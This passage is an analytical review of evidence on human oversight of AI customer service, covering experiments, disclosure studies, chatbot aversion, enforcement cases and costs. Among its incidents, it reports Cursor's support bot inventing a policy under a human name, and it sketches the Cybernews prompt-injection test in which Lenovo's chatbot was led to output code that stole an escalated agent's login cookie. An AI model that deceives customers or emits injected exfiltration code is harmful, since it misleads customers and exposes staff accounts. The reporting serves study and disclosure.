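None of these experiments compared reviewers with and without highlighted claims, special training, extra time or a requirement to record their own answer before seeing the draft, so they give no effect sizes for those remedies. Signal detection theory suggests that trials should measure sensitivity, which is how well reviewers tell wrong drafts from correct ones, separately from how readily they reject drafts. Highlighting doubtful statements should raise sensitivity if the highlights are usually right, but reviewers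 may then skim everything else and become more likely to miss errors that the software failed to highlight. Recording an answer first won't help reviewers who don't know the rule. Training could teach them the rule or merely make them more suspicious, and a trial that counts only caught errors could not distinguish these effects. Extra time helps only if reviewers spend it on evidence outside the draft, such as the delivery date.

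### Moral exercises for overseers

Better detection would not have helped professionals who saw the bias and put their employer's interests first. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) argue that oversight takes moral judgement as well as procedures, and that people can develop this judgement through structured practice. Their method borrows from early monastic communities, which made decisions through reflection and attentive listening.

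Three pilots ran between June and December 2024, with a company, a group of academic researchers and a group of students. Participants read about an AI application close to their own work and individually noted its risks. Each chose the risk they considered most serious and wrote one recommendation. They then sat in a circle and took turns reading their notes aloud, without comment, while the others wrote down what they heard. Finally, each read out someone else's recommendation that seemed especially relevant.

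A contact centre could use such a session to decide what its agents should object to. One agent might describe customers who give up after the third request for a photograph, and another might realise that she has stopped noticing such customers. This would help the centre choose a fairness standard and could make agents more willing to speak up.

However, the pilots do not show that the exercise improves oversight. Participants discussed the risks of an application but did not review individual outputs, so the pilots could not compare how often people caught bad ones. The researchers also moderated the sessions themselves, and a company's own managers might get less candid answers. Crafa and Scantamburlo draw on virtue ethics, in which good judgement grows through regular practice, so by their own reasoning a single session should change little. Reflection also cannot give an agent authority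 she lacks or release her from orders that harm customers.

### From doctors and bankers to a contact centre

A human agent has some advantages over the physicians. Return rules are simpler than medicine, and the order history often contains the fact needed to settle a case. The drafts she reviews are shorter than a clinical note. The customer is usually still in the chat and may object immediately, whereas a patient who gets false reassurance may act on it for days. Agents also ignore most drafts, at least with the older tools used in the field trials.

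A customer service agent's task is harder than the physicians' in other ways. She usually has less training and sees fewer errors than they did. Taobao's workers handled several chats at once and decided on a suggestion within seconds. An agent doing this has to remember which customer said what, and each interruption gives her a reason to accept a draft that reads well. No experiment described here varied the number of simultaneous chats, so the size of this effect is unknown.

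The supervised arrangement differs most from these experiments, which gave people one draft or one pair of applicants to judge. Baum and colleagues describe AI systems that take a stream of small, low-stakes actions whose combined effect can be severe. An AI assistant might ask for a receipt, then a photograph, then the original packaging. Each request is reasonable on its own, but together they wear the customer down, and a supervisor who glances at the chat between two of her own may never notice.

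The finding on unfairness probably applies to customer service more strongly than the catch rate does. The recruiters and bankers saw both applicants side by side, with gender and nationality labelled, and still did not correct the bias. A human agent sees one refund at a time, with no second customer to compare, so she would have to remember earlier cases to notice that the AI assistant offers less to people who write haltingly. Her own prejudices may affect her decisions less, because a chat shows fewer personal details than an application, though names and spelling can still reveal a good deal.

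A company can estimate how well its own staff catch errors by planting some in the drafts they review, rather than relying on results from doctors and bankers. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum write that checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while empirical tests take considerable resources in every setting where people oversee AI. For drafted replies, the time needed looks modest. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a remedy raises the catch rate from one-third to one-half, a company would need about 140 planted errors in each of two groups of agents, and somewhat more if it tests the same few agents repeatedly. At a minute per draft, that is about five hours in total. The company would also have to count how many good drafts each group rejects, because a group could catch more errors just by being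 more suspicious of every draft.

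## Experiments on how customers respond to a person's involvement

If a human agent overlooks a wrong reply, only the customer can still catch it. She may know something that shows the error, such as when her coat arrived, but whether she objects may depend on who she thinks is answering her. A person's involvement could make it easier for her to question an answer or make her more willing to accept it.

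### Loan advice from an AI and from bankers

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, describe an experiment with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict whether a borrower would default. It used seven facts about each loan, such as the interest rate and the borrower's income, and correctly predicted the outcome of 73 percent of the loans set aside for testing. For each loan, the AI gave a risk rating on a seven-step scale and recommended for or against investing.

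In September 2021, 27 bankers from two branches assessed ten loans each, first alone and then after seeing the AI's risk rating. They had the final say and could earn ten euros for a correct recommendation. The share of their recommendations that matched the AI's rose from about 59 to 70 percent after they saw the rating, so they considered it but did not always follow it.

The researchers then chose ten loans to show to customers and used the bankers' most common answer for each. The AI and the bankers were each right about seven of the ten, so the human check had not made the advice more accurate. The bankers had corrected one of the AI's mistakes but added one of their own, and both were wrong about two other loans.

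That autumn, research assistants recruited 137 customers in the two branches, and the analysis includes 130 of them. For each loan, customers decided whether to invest 100 euros or keep the money, once without advice and once with it. At least one customer in ten would receive the real payout from one decision. A random third of the customers received the AI's advice. Another third received the bankers' advice and were told that a banker had worked with an AI. The rest received the same bankers' advice with no mention of the AI.

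On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers followed it 79 percent of the time when it came from a banker working with an AI and 68 percent of the time when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points after adjusting for differences between customers and between the pieces of advice.

The banker gave these customers no more agency, meaning the ability to know, choose, contest and leave. They read the advice on a screen and could not ask her about it. The researchers told them it came from one banker, but it combined the most common answers of several, so perhaps no single banker would have defended all ten recommendations.

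### Why the banker's name was persuasive

Customers might reasonably follow a banker more if they expect her to improve on the AI. Yang and colleagues found little sign of this. Customers who didn't know about the AI followed the advice at least as often as those who did, so the combination of banker and AI was not the attraction. (This also suggests that a company gains little by hiding its agents' use of AI, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.)

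The gap between banker and AI was 21 points for riskier loans and about 9 points for safer ones, though the smaller gap could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people who feel uncertain rely more on emotional cues. But among the four loans with identical advice, the advice was to avoid both riskier loans and invest in both safer ones, so customers may simply have taken a banker's warning more seriously than an AI's.

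The descriptions of the advisers also differed. Only customers advised by a banker read that her commission gave her no incentive to mislead them, which is a sensible reason to trust someone.

An online experiment in 2024 removed these differences by giving all participants the same advice, which they learned was right in about 70 percent of cases. Half read that it came from an AI, and half that it came from a banker who had used one. Among the 87 people in the analysis, those who were told it came from the banker followed it 7 percentage points more often. Before they learned who their adviser was, participants had estimated that a banker alone would be right 65 percent of the time, an AI 69 percent and a banker with an AI 76 percent. Adjusting for these expectations hardly changed the result.

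Participants who had been unsure of their first decisions felt more comfortable relying on the adviser when a banker was involved, and those who felt more comfortable followed the advice more. Yang and colleagues found no such pattern for belief in the adviser's competence, and they conclude that the banker works mainly as an emotional cue. The evidence for comfort as the cause is modest, because the sample was small, they tested five possible explanations, and they did not vary comfort itself. There is stronger evidence that the name matters when the advice and its stated accuracy are the same, because they assigned the name at random.

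### When the advice is wrong

If a cue works by making people comfortable, it should also make them more likely to follow wrong advice, as Yang and colleagues warn. Their field data cannot confirm this, because the advice on all four loans with identical recommendations was right, and on every loan the bankers got wrong, the AI had given a different risk rating or recommendation. The online experiment included three wrong recommendations, but its main result is an average over all ten.

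In the bank's case, Yang and colleagues find that final payoffs were about 45 percent higher for customers who had the banker's advice than for those who had the AI's. The estimate uses a logarithmic scale, on which losing the whole 100 euros counts far more than missing a profit, so it does not mean 45 percent more euros. It also adjusts for each combination of loan and advice, so it rests almost entirely on the four loans where the banker and the AI gave the same correct advice. On those loans, customers who follow the advice more often can be expected to do better.

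Based on the loans' terms and outcomes, a customer who followed every recommendation from the bankers would have ended with about 111 euros per loan on average, and one who followed every recommendation from the AI with about 107. Across all three groups, customers' choices were worth 115 euros on average before they received advice and 111 afterwards. One reason for the drop is that both the AI and the bankers advised against a loan that would have turned 100 euros into 231. The advice may still have suited cautious customers, since payoffs varied less after it.

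In customer service, the cue can offset part of the benefit of a human check. Suppose an AI assistant gives 1,000 customers the same false return deadline. If 65 percent accept it from software, 650 lose their refunds. If a human agent's name raises acceptance to 72 percent, as in the online experiment, the outcome depends on how many of the replies she corrects:

| Share of wrong replies the human agent corrects | Customers who lose their refund |
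|---|---|
| No human agent involved | 650 |
| 0% | 720 |
| 10% | 648 |
| 33.6%, as in the earlier worked example | 478 |

A human agent has to correct about one wrong reply in ten before customers are better off than with the software alone. The threshold is (u₂ − u₁) / u₂, where u₁ is the share of customers who accept a wrong reply from software and u₂ is the share who accept it from a person. A contact centre would have to measure both shares, because people may react differently to a refused refund than to investment advice. When the AI assistant's answer is right, the sign that a person is involved can spare the customer a pointless dispute.

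### Telling customers that people work behind a chatbot

Unlike the bank's customers, customers of the telecommunications company that Gnewuch and colleagues studied did not always know from the start whether a person was involved. Over two weeks in February 2019, the researchers randomly assigned 8,966 customers to one of four versions of the company's chat. In all four, the chatbot introduced itself as "Lisa, an automated chatbot", and employees stepped in when its confidence was low.

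In one version, the welcome message said that a human colleague would answer any question the chatbot could not. In another, the chatbot announced the colleague when she stepped in. A third version did both, and the fourth never mentioned her.

| Version | Words per customer message | Employee replies per chat | Employee time per chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of employees | 7.1 | 0.74 | 38 seconds |
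| Mentioned at the start | 8.8 | 1.03 | 53 seconds |
| Mentioned when an employee stepped in | 7.2 | 1.02 | 54 seconds |
| Mentioned at both points | 8.9 | 1.26 | 63 seconds |

Customers who knew about the employees from the start wrote longer and more natural sentences. A customer might greet the chatbot, explain that her bill had just arrived and ask for help, instead of typing "wrong bill". This older type of chatbot processed keywords better than full sentences, so it passed more of the longer messages to employees. In an exploratory analysis, Gnewuch and colleagues estimate that disclosure raised the cost of the employees' involvement by 38 to 70 percent.

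Longer messages don't fully explain why employees sent more replies. When the chatbot mentioned the employee only as she stepped in, customers' messages were hardly longer than when it never mentioned her, yet employees sent about as many replies as when it mentioned them at the start. Perhaps customers asked more questions once they learned that a person had joined the chat. An AI assistant built on a language model would handle full sentences much better, so longer messages should create less extra work for employees today, though customers who want to talk to a person might still add to it.

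The additional replies did not solve more problems. The researchers rated how fully each chat had resolved the customer's problem and found no difference between the versions. The employees were working with the same prepared answers as the chatbot, which may be why their extra time did not help.

In another online experiment, with 288 participants, Gnewuch and colleagues examined why people wrote differently. Concern about making a good impression rose from an average of 2.7 on a seven-point scale to between 3.5 and 3.7 when the chat mentioned a person. The field experiment gives no clear sign that a person's presence makes customers more compliant, as it might if wanting to seem pleasant made them slower to insist on a refund. Customers who knew about the employees from the start were more likely to ask for one, although only 3.3 percent of all chats contained such a request, and the tone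 of their messages was slightly more negative.

Disclosure gave customers more agency in one respect, because they knew who might read their messages and could decide what to write. Employees stepped in during 61 percent of chats, so many customers in the undisclosed version were writing to a person without knowing it. Most participants in the online experiment said they would want to be told and would feel fooled if they found out later. Saving staff time is a weak reason to deceive customers, regardless of what the law requires companies to disclose.

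### Questions people would rather ask software

Some customers are more comfortable when no person is involved. Gnewuch and colleagues cite 2018 research by Følstad and colleagues in which people worried less about asking a customer service chatbot naive questions because they did not feel judged. Gnewuch and colleagues also note that patients can find it easier to raise sensitive subjects with a machine. Someone behind on a phone bill may likewise prefer to ask software how to pay in instalments.

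A customer who wants to tell something only to a machine is worse off when a person reads every message. If the company tells her that a person is reading, she may not ask her question at all, and if it doesn't, she unknowingly reveals the information to a stranger. The company could instead let the software answer general questions privately and ask her permission before passing the conversation to a person.

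University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023) describes experiments in which Castelo and his team randomly assigned people to deal with a human or a chatbot, and told some of those with a chatbot that it was human. People who believed they were dealing with a bot thought less of the service, even when it was equally good. Gnewuch and colleagues, summarizing this research, say one reason is that customers see chatbots as a way for companies to cut costs. In one experiment, the team overcame the bias by using a bot that was much faster than a person.

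This kind of bias could partly explain the low ratings in Taobao's supervised trial, if customers realised they were talking to software.

### What customers avoid when they avoid a chatbot

Gartner (2026), a firm that sells research and advice to companies, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026. Only 27 percent said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. This does not show how many people would prefer a person to a chatbot that works.

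The academic survey in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025) helps explain the reluctance. It asked 400 people to recall a recent customer service episode. Between 77 and 79 percent of those who had used a chatbot waited less than a minute, compared with 24 to 33 percent of those who had dealt with a person. But chatbots resolved only 34 to 42 percent of requests, while human agents resolved 79 to 87 percent. Average satisfaction was 2.2 out of 5 for chatbots and 3.1 for human agents. The survey relies on memory, and people may bring different problems to chatbots than to human agents, but the results give customers some reason to expect a chatbot to fail.

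Kagan and colleagues ran experiments to separate dislike of software from dislike of failure. Participants chose between queuing for a live agent, who always solved the problem, and using a chatbot, which served them immediately but failed with a known probability. If the chatbot failed, they had to queue for an agent. Payment was the same either way, and each participant had to sit through the waits from three of their 33 choices in real time.

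A company might expect customers to choose the route that is shorter on average. If each stage takes 20 seconds, reaching a live agent directly takes two stages, or 40 seconds. A chatbot that succeeds half the time also takes 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40 seconds on average, because customers it fails to help must then go through both live-agent stages. If it succeeds three times in four, the average falls to 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 30 seconds, making the chatbot the shorter route.

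Many participants avoided the chatbot route even when it was faster on average. The share who chose it was then 10 to 70 percentage points lower than it would have been if everyone had minimised their expected wait. Most of this reluctance remained when the researchers removed every mention of chatbots and people and showed only two unnamed ways of waiting. Participants disliked being passed from one stage to another, even when they knew exactly how long each stage would take, and disliked it more when they did not know whether a second stage would follow. Kagan and colleagues call this gatekeeper aversion, after the staff in hospitals or hotels who deal with simple requests and pass on the rest. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), which models such systems mathematically, adds that customers may remember abrupt transfers particularly well.

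The label "chatbot" had less effect. In two preliminary tests, both routes had the same stages and chance of success, and only the label and pictures differed. About half the participants chose the human (56 of 113 in one test and 49 of 100 in the other). In the main experiment, the chatbot label put people off further only when the waits were longer. The tests may understate the preference for people, because the "human" was only a few prompts on a screen. Participants chose the chatbot somewhat less often when research assistants served them through a real chat.

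When customers say they want a person, they may therefore often just want the problem solved in one go. But they can have other reasons. These participants had no grievance to explain or decision to contest, and in a disputed refund a person can listen to the customer's side as well as resolve the problem.

### An easier route to a person

Kagan and colleagues also tested what makes people more willing to start with a chatbot. More participants chose the chatbot when the wait for an agent after it failed was shorter. Showing the average total time for each route raised the share who chose the chatbot by up to 20 percentage points when waits were long. When waits were short, more participants chose a chatbot that reported when it could not solve a problem than one that always proposed a solution, right or wrong.

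These results suggest that customers are more willing to try the software when they know they can quickly switch to a person, yet companies sometimes make a person hard to reach because they fear that customers will skip the software. The timing of the offer may matter too. Huang and Dootson (2022), as summarised by Gnewuch and colleagues, found that imagined customer encounters turned more aggressive when people learned they could speak to an employee only after the chatbot had failed. An early offer might also prevent some of the emotional escalations that Taobao's workers handled badly.

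Giving customers faster access to a person after a chatbot fails them can be unfair to customers who go straight to a person. Kagan and colleagues used the participants' choices to simulate a queue in which customers whom the chatbot had failed waited 10 percent less than those who had asked for a person directly. More customers started with the chatbot, and the company needed fewer staff. But the simulation held the average wait constant, so customers who went straight to a person waited longer. The published version, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, treats queues and staffing as part of the decision to add a chatbot.

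A small difference of this kind leaves customers a real choice. A company could also increase chatbot use by making the direct queue so long that hardly anyone has time to wait in it. Either approach would raise the share of customers who start with the chatbot, so the company would have to report the wait for a person alongside that share to show whether customers chose the chatbot or gave up on the direct queue.

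## Incident, enforcement and audit records

Court rulings, regulators' complaints and incident databases cover only harm that somebody noticed and pursued. They often include the messages exchanged, so they can show step by step how a company wronged a customer and what its staff did about it. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because they leave out other failures and nobody has counted all the customer contacts.

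### How a failure gets into the record

The number of recorded cases is the number of contacts multiplied by the share in which the company wrongs a customer and by the chance that such a wrong becomes public. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI assistants and human agents each handle a million contacts. The assistants wrong the customer in 0.2 percent of contacts and one such case in 200 becomes public, which makes 10 recorded cases. The human agents wrong the customer in 0.4 percent, but only one case in 4,000 becomes public, which makes one recorded case. The record would contain ten times as many AI failures, although the human agents wronged twice as many customers. In practice, wrongs by AI assistants are probably more likely to become public, because a chatbot's false answer can be saved as a screenshot and makes a good news story, while a false answer on the telephone usually leaves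 the customer without evidence.

Companies' own publications do little to fill the gap. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) estimate that 62 percent of the world's 1,000 largest listed companies don't publicly acknowledge any risk from AI, though a company may manage a risk without mentioning it. They also note that many AI risks have no base rates, and that AI systems change too quickly for past incidents to predict future harm well. Their study covers AI risks in general, but both points apply to customer service.

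### When no person checked the answer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline did not accept applications after the trip, as stated on a page linked from the chatbot's reply.

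According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt then bought two one-way tickets, applied for the refund within a week and exchanged emails with the airline into February 2023 without success. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot, told customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

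Rivers found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its rules. It owed Moffatt a duty of care but had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on the chatbot's answer. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. The fares and taxes listed in the ruling give damages of 670.88 dollars, because two of its sums are off by ten dollars each. As Business Law Today notes, this is not a court decision, but it shows a tribunal refusing to let a company leave nobody responsible for a harm.

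A human agent who knew the rule and read the chatbot's reply before Moffatt did would have caught the error. But representatives dealt with Moffatt at two later points and did not prevent the loss. Moffatt telephoned the airline on the day of the death, and a representative quoted a fare of about 380 dollars each way. There is no evidence that they discussed late applications, so the representative had no reason to correct what the chatbot had said. In February 2023, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A representative admitted that it contained "misleading words" and said that Air Canada had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not pay the refund, which required someone with the authority and the will to put the error right.

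The ruling does not show that a language model invented the rule, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Journalists and executives still often cite the case as an example of this. Amiram Shachar, a security executive quoted in *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), groups it with other hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. The reply may instead have been prepared text that an employee wrote or failed to update. If so, correcting the text once would have protected every later customer, without a human agent reading each chat.

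The invented policy at Cursor, an AI tool for programmers made by Anysphere, is a clearer example of hallucination. In April 2025, some users found that switching devices logged them out. One wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam", an AI bot, saying that the logouts were expected. According to eWeek, the email claimed that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription", but no such policy existed. Michael Truell, an Anysphere co-founder, wrote on Reddit that the answer came from "a front-line AI support bot" and that the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts.

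The email deceived the customer about the rule, and the human name could make him think a person had looked into his problem. A human agent who hadn't been told about the bug might also have guessed wrongly, but she could have seen that she had no policy to cite and asked the engineers. Truell corrected the answer only after the complaint had spread among programmers, who were unusually well placed to suspect a bug and publicise it. The damage to the company is less certain than the false answer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* states only that the incident "reportedly" led to cancellations.

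Customers often cannot tell whether a person checked an answer. In *The Future of Customer Support is Lies, I Guess*, published on aphyr, the programmer Kyle Kingsbury describes asking support at TrueNAS, which sells data storage systems, about moving his device to another version of its software. One reply confused a feature that protects data when a disk fails with one that keeps a system running when a controller fails. When he asked about the difference, the next reply explained it correctly but did not acknowledge the earlier mistake. OSnews quotes Kingsbury as suspecting that pressure on agents to clear an endless backlog is to blame, and insisting that people must still review what the software writes. His account does not establish whether anyone reviewed these replies. The case belongs with the evidence on missed errors if someone did, and otherwise with the Air Canada and Cursor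 cases.

Sometimes a chatbot writes exactly what the company wants customers to see. In January 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, sued JustAnswer, a website where customers pay to ask experts questions. According to the complaint, as summarised in Mondaq's *A New Year, A New FTC Subscription Action* (2026), a chatbot in some versions of the sign-up process told customers they could join for 5 dollars, and this message stayed on the screen beside the registration form. Confirming the form also started a monthly subscription costing 28 to 125 dollars, depending on the plan. The form disclosed the recurring fee in a short paragraph that was smaller and less prominent than the rest.

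If these allegations are true, a human agent following the same script would have misled customers in the same way. She would have helped only if she was free to add that the service cost at least 28 dollars a month. The case probably involves more customers than Air Canada's or Cursor's, and a final check by a person would have helped least here, because the message was what the company intended.

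### When the human agent was the obstacle

Vonage sells telephone service over the internet on contracts that renew until the customer cancels. New customers could sign up on its website within minutes at any hour. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* (2022), customers between 2017 and 2022 could cancel only by speaking to a "retention" agent, an employee whose job was to persuade them to stay. Vonage had previously offered its business customers an online cancellation form, but removed it in early 2017 to reduce cancellations.

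Customers first had to reach a retention agent, through a special number that was hard to find on the website and open for fewer hours than the main line. Those who called the main line might have to wait in one queue for a general agent and then in another for a retention agent. From September 2020, most residential customers and many small businesses could reach Vonage only by chat. They had to wait for a chat agent, who would then phone them and either transfer them to a retention agent or arrange for one to call back. A manager described customers whose chats nobody ever answered.

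Once a customer got through, the agent had to follow a script that required asking several "probing questions", making at least two alternative offers and overcoming the customer's resistance to them. Vonage disciplined agents who skipped these steps. It also paid bonuses based on the "save rate", the share of cancelling customers an agent persuaded to stay.

Judging agents by their save rate can delay even customers whom nobody expects to persuade. Suppose an agent takes 20 calls, persuades 6 customers to stay and cancels the other 14 accounts. Her save rate is 6/20, or 30 percent. If she instead passes 4 of the most determined customers to a supervisor, and those calls no longer count towards her rate, it rises to 6/16, or 37.5 percent. She has persuaded no one else, but those four customers have to start again with another person. The FTC alleges that Vonage's agents escalated cancellations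 to supervisors instead of processing them, and that the company called this "dodging" and "gaming" the save rate.

Vonage's staff knew that customers were struggling to cancel, but the company's rules left them unable to fix the problem. One employee wrote that most people trying to cancel had already moved their numbers to another company and "do NOT want to have a Save conversation". A customer service representative told one customer that the retention team's phone system was faulty and that he could only give her the number so she could keep trying.

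Vonage settled the case, and the FTC announced that the company would pay $100 million for refunds and let customers cancel by the same method they had used to sign up. Subscription Insider's *389,106 Vonage subscribers to receive refunds from the FTC* gives the number of recipients, so refunds would average at most about $257 each.

The allegations never went to trial. Kelley Drye's *The FTC's case against Vonage*, a law firm's analysis, finds some of the facts unclear. The complaint does not clearly separate customers caught by automatic renewal from those who had accepted a one-year contract in return for a discount. This matters more for the claims about termination fees than for those about retention calls, where the FTC quotes Vonage's internal emails. The firm notes that Vonage had already settled similar claims with 32 states. The order bans unnecessary steps in cancelling, including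 "dark patterns", which it defines as user interfaces that impede a customer's choice. A conversation with a human agent is not clearly a user interface, so the wider ban on unnecessary steps may restrain retention scripts more than the ban on dark patterns does.

The obstacles in later cases were human agents, screens or both. Mondaq's *FTC And State AGs Continue To Scrutinize Subscription Practices* (2026) describes the cases against Amazon and Uber, and FOX 11 Los Angeles' *FTC Uber lawsuit* adds that some Uber customers allegedly still had to contact customer service after working through the screens. The two newest cases concern business customers. Crowell & Moring's *Federal, State, And Local Regulators Sue Toast Over B2B Advertising And Subscriptions* (2026) covers a supplier of restaurant software, and Sheppard's *FTC And Washington Challenge Payment Processor's Sales And Cancellation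 Practices* (2026) covers a card payment processor.

| Company | Alleged obstacle to cancelling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vonage, 2022 | Mandatory calls with retention agents | 100 million dollars for refunds |
| Amazon, settled in 2025 | A complicated online process for leaving its Prime subscription | 1 billion dollars in penalties and 1.5 billion in refunds |
| Uber, complaint amended in December 2025 | Up to 23 screens, and for some customers also a contact with customer service | Uber denied the allegations |
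| Toast, sued in October 2026 | Written notice, a conversation with retention staff, and transfers while charges continued | Undecided; Toast disputes the claims |
| Payment processor, sued in November 2026 | Repeated delays and deflection while billing continued | Proposed judgment of 32.1 million dollars, most of it suspended |

Toast also disputes that a law on online subscriptions applies to its contracts with restaurants, Market Business News' *Toast faces FTC lawsuit over restaurant software fees and cancellations* reports. In another complaint, the FTC alleged that a company had trained its staff to reject cancellations made by telephone or email, according to Mondaq's *FTC's Click-to-Cancel Rule Gets New Life*. The agency has also objected to companies asking customers to justify leaving, and one such complaint described by Mondaq also cites unresponsive customer support.

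Amazon's case shows that a company can obstruct customers without human agents. An AI assistant could also follow Vonage's script. It would answer immediately, so customers wouldn't have to queue, but it would make both offers to every customer, while a sympathetic human agent might risk a reprimand and skip the second. A cancel button would have protected Vonage's customers better than either an AI assistant or a human agent, and those who wanted to hear about cheaper plans could still have asked for a person.

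### When support staff gave away customer data

Human agents need access to customers' records to do their job, and some misuse it. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, announced in May 2025 that criminals had bribed some of its support workers outside the United States to copy customer data. The data included names, addresses, account balances and images of identity documents, but no passwords. The criminals wanted to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money. They also demanded 20 million dollars from Coinbase to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, offered the same sum as a reward for information about the criminals, and promised to reimburse customers who had been tricked into sending them money.

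Coinbase said the theft affected less than 1 percent of the customers who made transactions in a given month, and expected it to cost the company between 180 and 400 million dollars. Coinbase had an interest in presenting the theft as limited, but it had to report the incident to investors and state authorities, and it had little reason to invent a bribe that made its own supervision look weak.

An AI assistant in place of these workers could not have taken the money. But when a person supervises the assistant or takes over from it, the company usually has to give that person access to the same records. Each person with access is someone criminals can bribe, so adding people to catch wrong answers can increase the risk to privacy.

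People also give access away because someone deceives them. In 2025, the cleaning products company Clorox sued the outsourcing company Cognizant over a 2023 cyberattack. Clorox alleges that Cognizant's help desk workers reset passwords for a caller pretending to be a Clorox employee without checking his identity. Cognizant disputes responsibility for the attack. The help desk served Clorox's staff, but customer service agents who reset passwords face the same trick. Agents who want to help and have other callers waiting have reasons to skip an identity check, but ordinary software could block the reset until they complete it.

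AI assistants can be deceived too. In August 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews tested Lena, the support chatbot of the computer maker Lenovo. They asked it about a laptop and, in the same message, told it to format the answer as code for a web page. Lena produced code that could send information to a server they chose. The researchers then asked for a human agent. When the agent opened the conversation, her browser ran the code and sent out the cookie that kept her logged in to the support system. An attacker could have used that cookie to enter the system as her. Lenovo fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

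This was a test, and there is no sign that it exposed any customer's data. The escalation to a human agent completed the attack. The agent was not careless, since companies want agents to open the conversation when a customer asks for a person, and she could not see the code before it ran.

Bribery and deception call for some of the same precautions. A company can limit an agent or AI assistant to the record of the customer in the conversation, hide identity documents from anyone who does not need them, and flag any account that opens unusually many files. These measures do not rely on every worker being honest or on the assistant recognising every trick. A bribed worker can copy only the files she can reach, and dismissing her leaves her colleagues' access in place. A trick that works on an AI assistant may work in every conversation until the company fixes the assistant, and may then stop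 working in all of them at once.

### When human agents treated customers unequally

Unequal treatment rarely produces an incident report, because a customer who gets no answer does not know that somebody else got one. Researchers have to compare many customers to find it, either by analysing real requests or by running an audit, in which they send invented requests that differ only in the sender's apparent race or another characteristic. Unlike rulings and complaints, these studies include all the requests in the sample, even those that went well, so they can estimate a rate.

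In *Racial Bias in Customer Service* (2022), Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann examined complaints that customers had sent to major American airlines on Twitter, where airline staff chose which messages to answer. The airlines were less likely to respond to African American customers than to otherwise similar white customers.

The study covers real customers with real problems, so it is directly relevant to customer service. However, the researchers did not control who complained about what. They could adjust for differences they measured, but some complaints may also have differed in ways they did not measure, such as how easily a short public message could settle the problem. Any discrimination may also have been unintentional, because an employee who picks a few messages from a long list can favour certain customers without noticing.

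An audit removes this uncertainty by assigning the name at random. In *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (2019), Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos emailed simple questions to more than 19,000 local public offices in the United States, such as libraries and school districts. Senders with names common among white Americans received an answer 72 percent of the time. For names common among Black Americans, the rate was almost 4 percentage points lower, and the answers were also less likely to be cordial. The gap may be larger or smaller in a company that loses money when it ignores a customer.

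A gap of 4 percentage points means that about 40 more people in every 1,000 who write get no reply. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 72 and 68 percent, a company would need about 2,050 messages from each group, which is more than a supervisor will compare by reading chats one at a time.

An AI assistant that answers every message would close this gap, since nobody would choose whom to ignore. It could still give some customers worse answers, for instance if it misunderstands how they write. A human agent would not reliably correct that. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the recruiters and bankers let a biased AI influence them and also brought biases of their own.

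The same audit can test AI assistants and human agents for discrimination. A company can send its AI assistant thousands of pairs of refund requests that differ only in the customer's name or dialect, and compare the offers. Testing human agents this way takes up their working time and requires deceiving them, and real customers may wait longer while agents answer invented requests. A company could reduce these problems by first comparing the refunds its agents have already granted on similar claims, then using invented requests only where it finds an unexplained difference.

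## What keeping people in the work costs

The company has to pay for the time human agents spend checking drafts, taking over chats or waiting for the next customer who wants to talk to a person. If it pays for too little of this time, customers wait longer and the remaining workers have a harder job.

### The price of a contact

Published figures for the cost of a customer contact are mostly old or come from companies that sell software. Gartner estimated in 2019 that a contact by phone, live chat or email cost about $8 and a self-service contact about 10 cents. The self-service figure covers websites and apps, not AI assistants. Intercom launched its Fin assistant in 2023 at 99 cents per resolved conversation, and Salesforce launched Agentforce in 2024 at $2 per conversation. These list prices leave out the client's own spending. In ITPro's *How viable is AI customer care*, Paul Dongha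 of the bank NatWest warns of substantial costs for connecting AI to older systems, retraining models and monitoring compliance.

An assistant that fails often can cost more than it saves, because the company pays for the assistant and then for a person. Suppose the assistant costs f per conversation, a human agent costs h per conversation, and the assistant resolves a share r of conversations. The average cost is f + (1 − r)h, which is lower than h only if r is greater than f/h. At 2 dollars for the assistant and 8 dollars for the person, the assistant has to resolve more than 25 percent of conversations. If an outsourced agent costs 3 dollars, the assistant has to resolve more than two-thirds. These thresholds rise to about 38 and 72 percent if the agent needs 20 percent longer with customers the assistant has already failed to help.

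In the survey by Kagan and colleagues, customers recalled chatbots resolving 34 to 42 percent of their requests. At that rate, a chatbot would save money compared with an 8-dollar agent but not a 3-dollar one. Newer assistants may well do better, but a company that counts a request as resolved whenever the customer goes silent will overestimate the share its assistant resolves.

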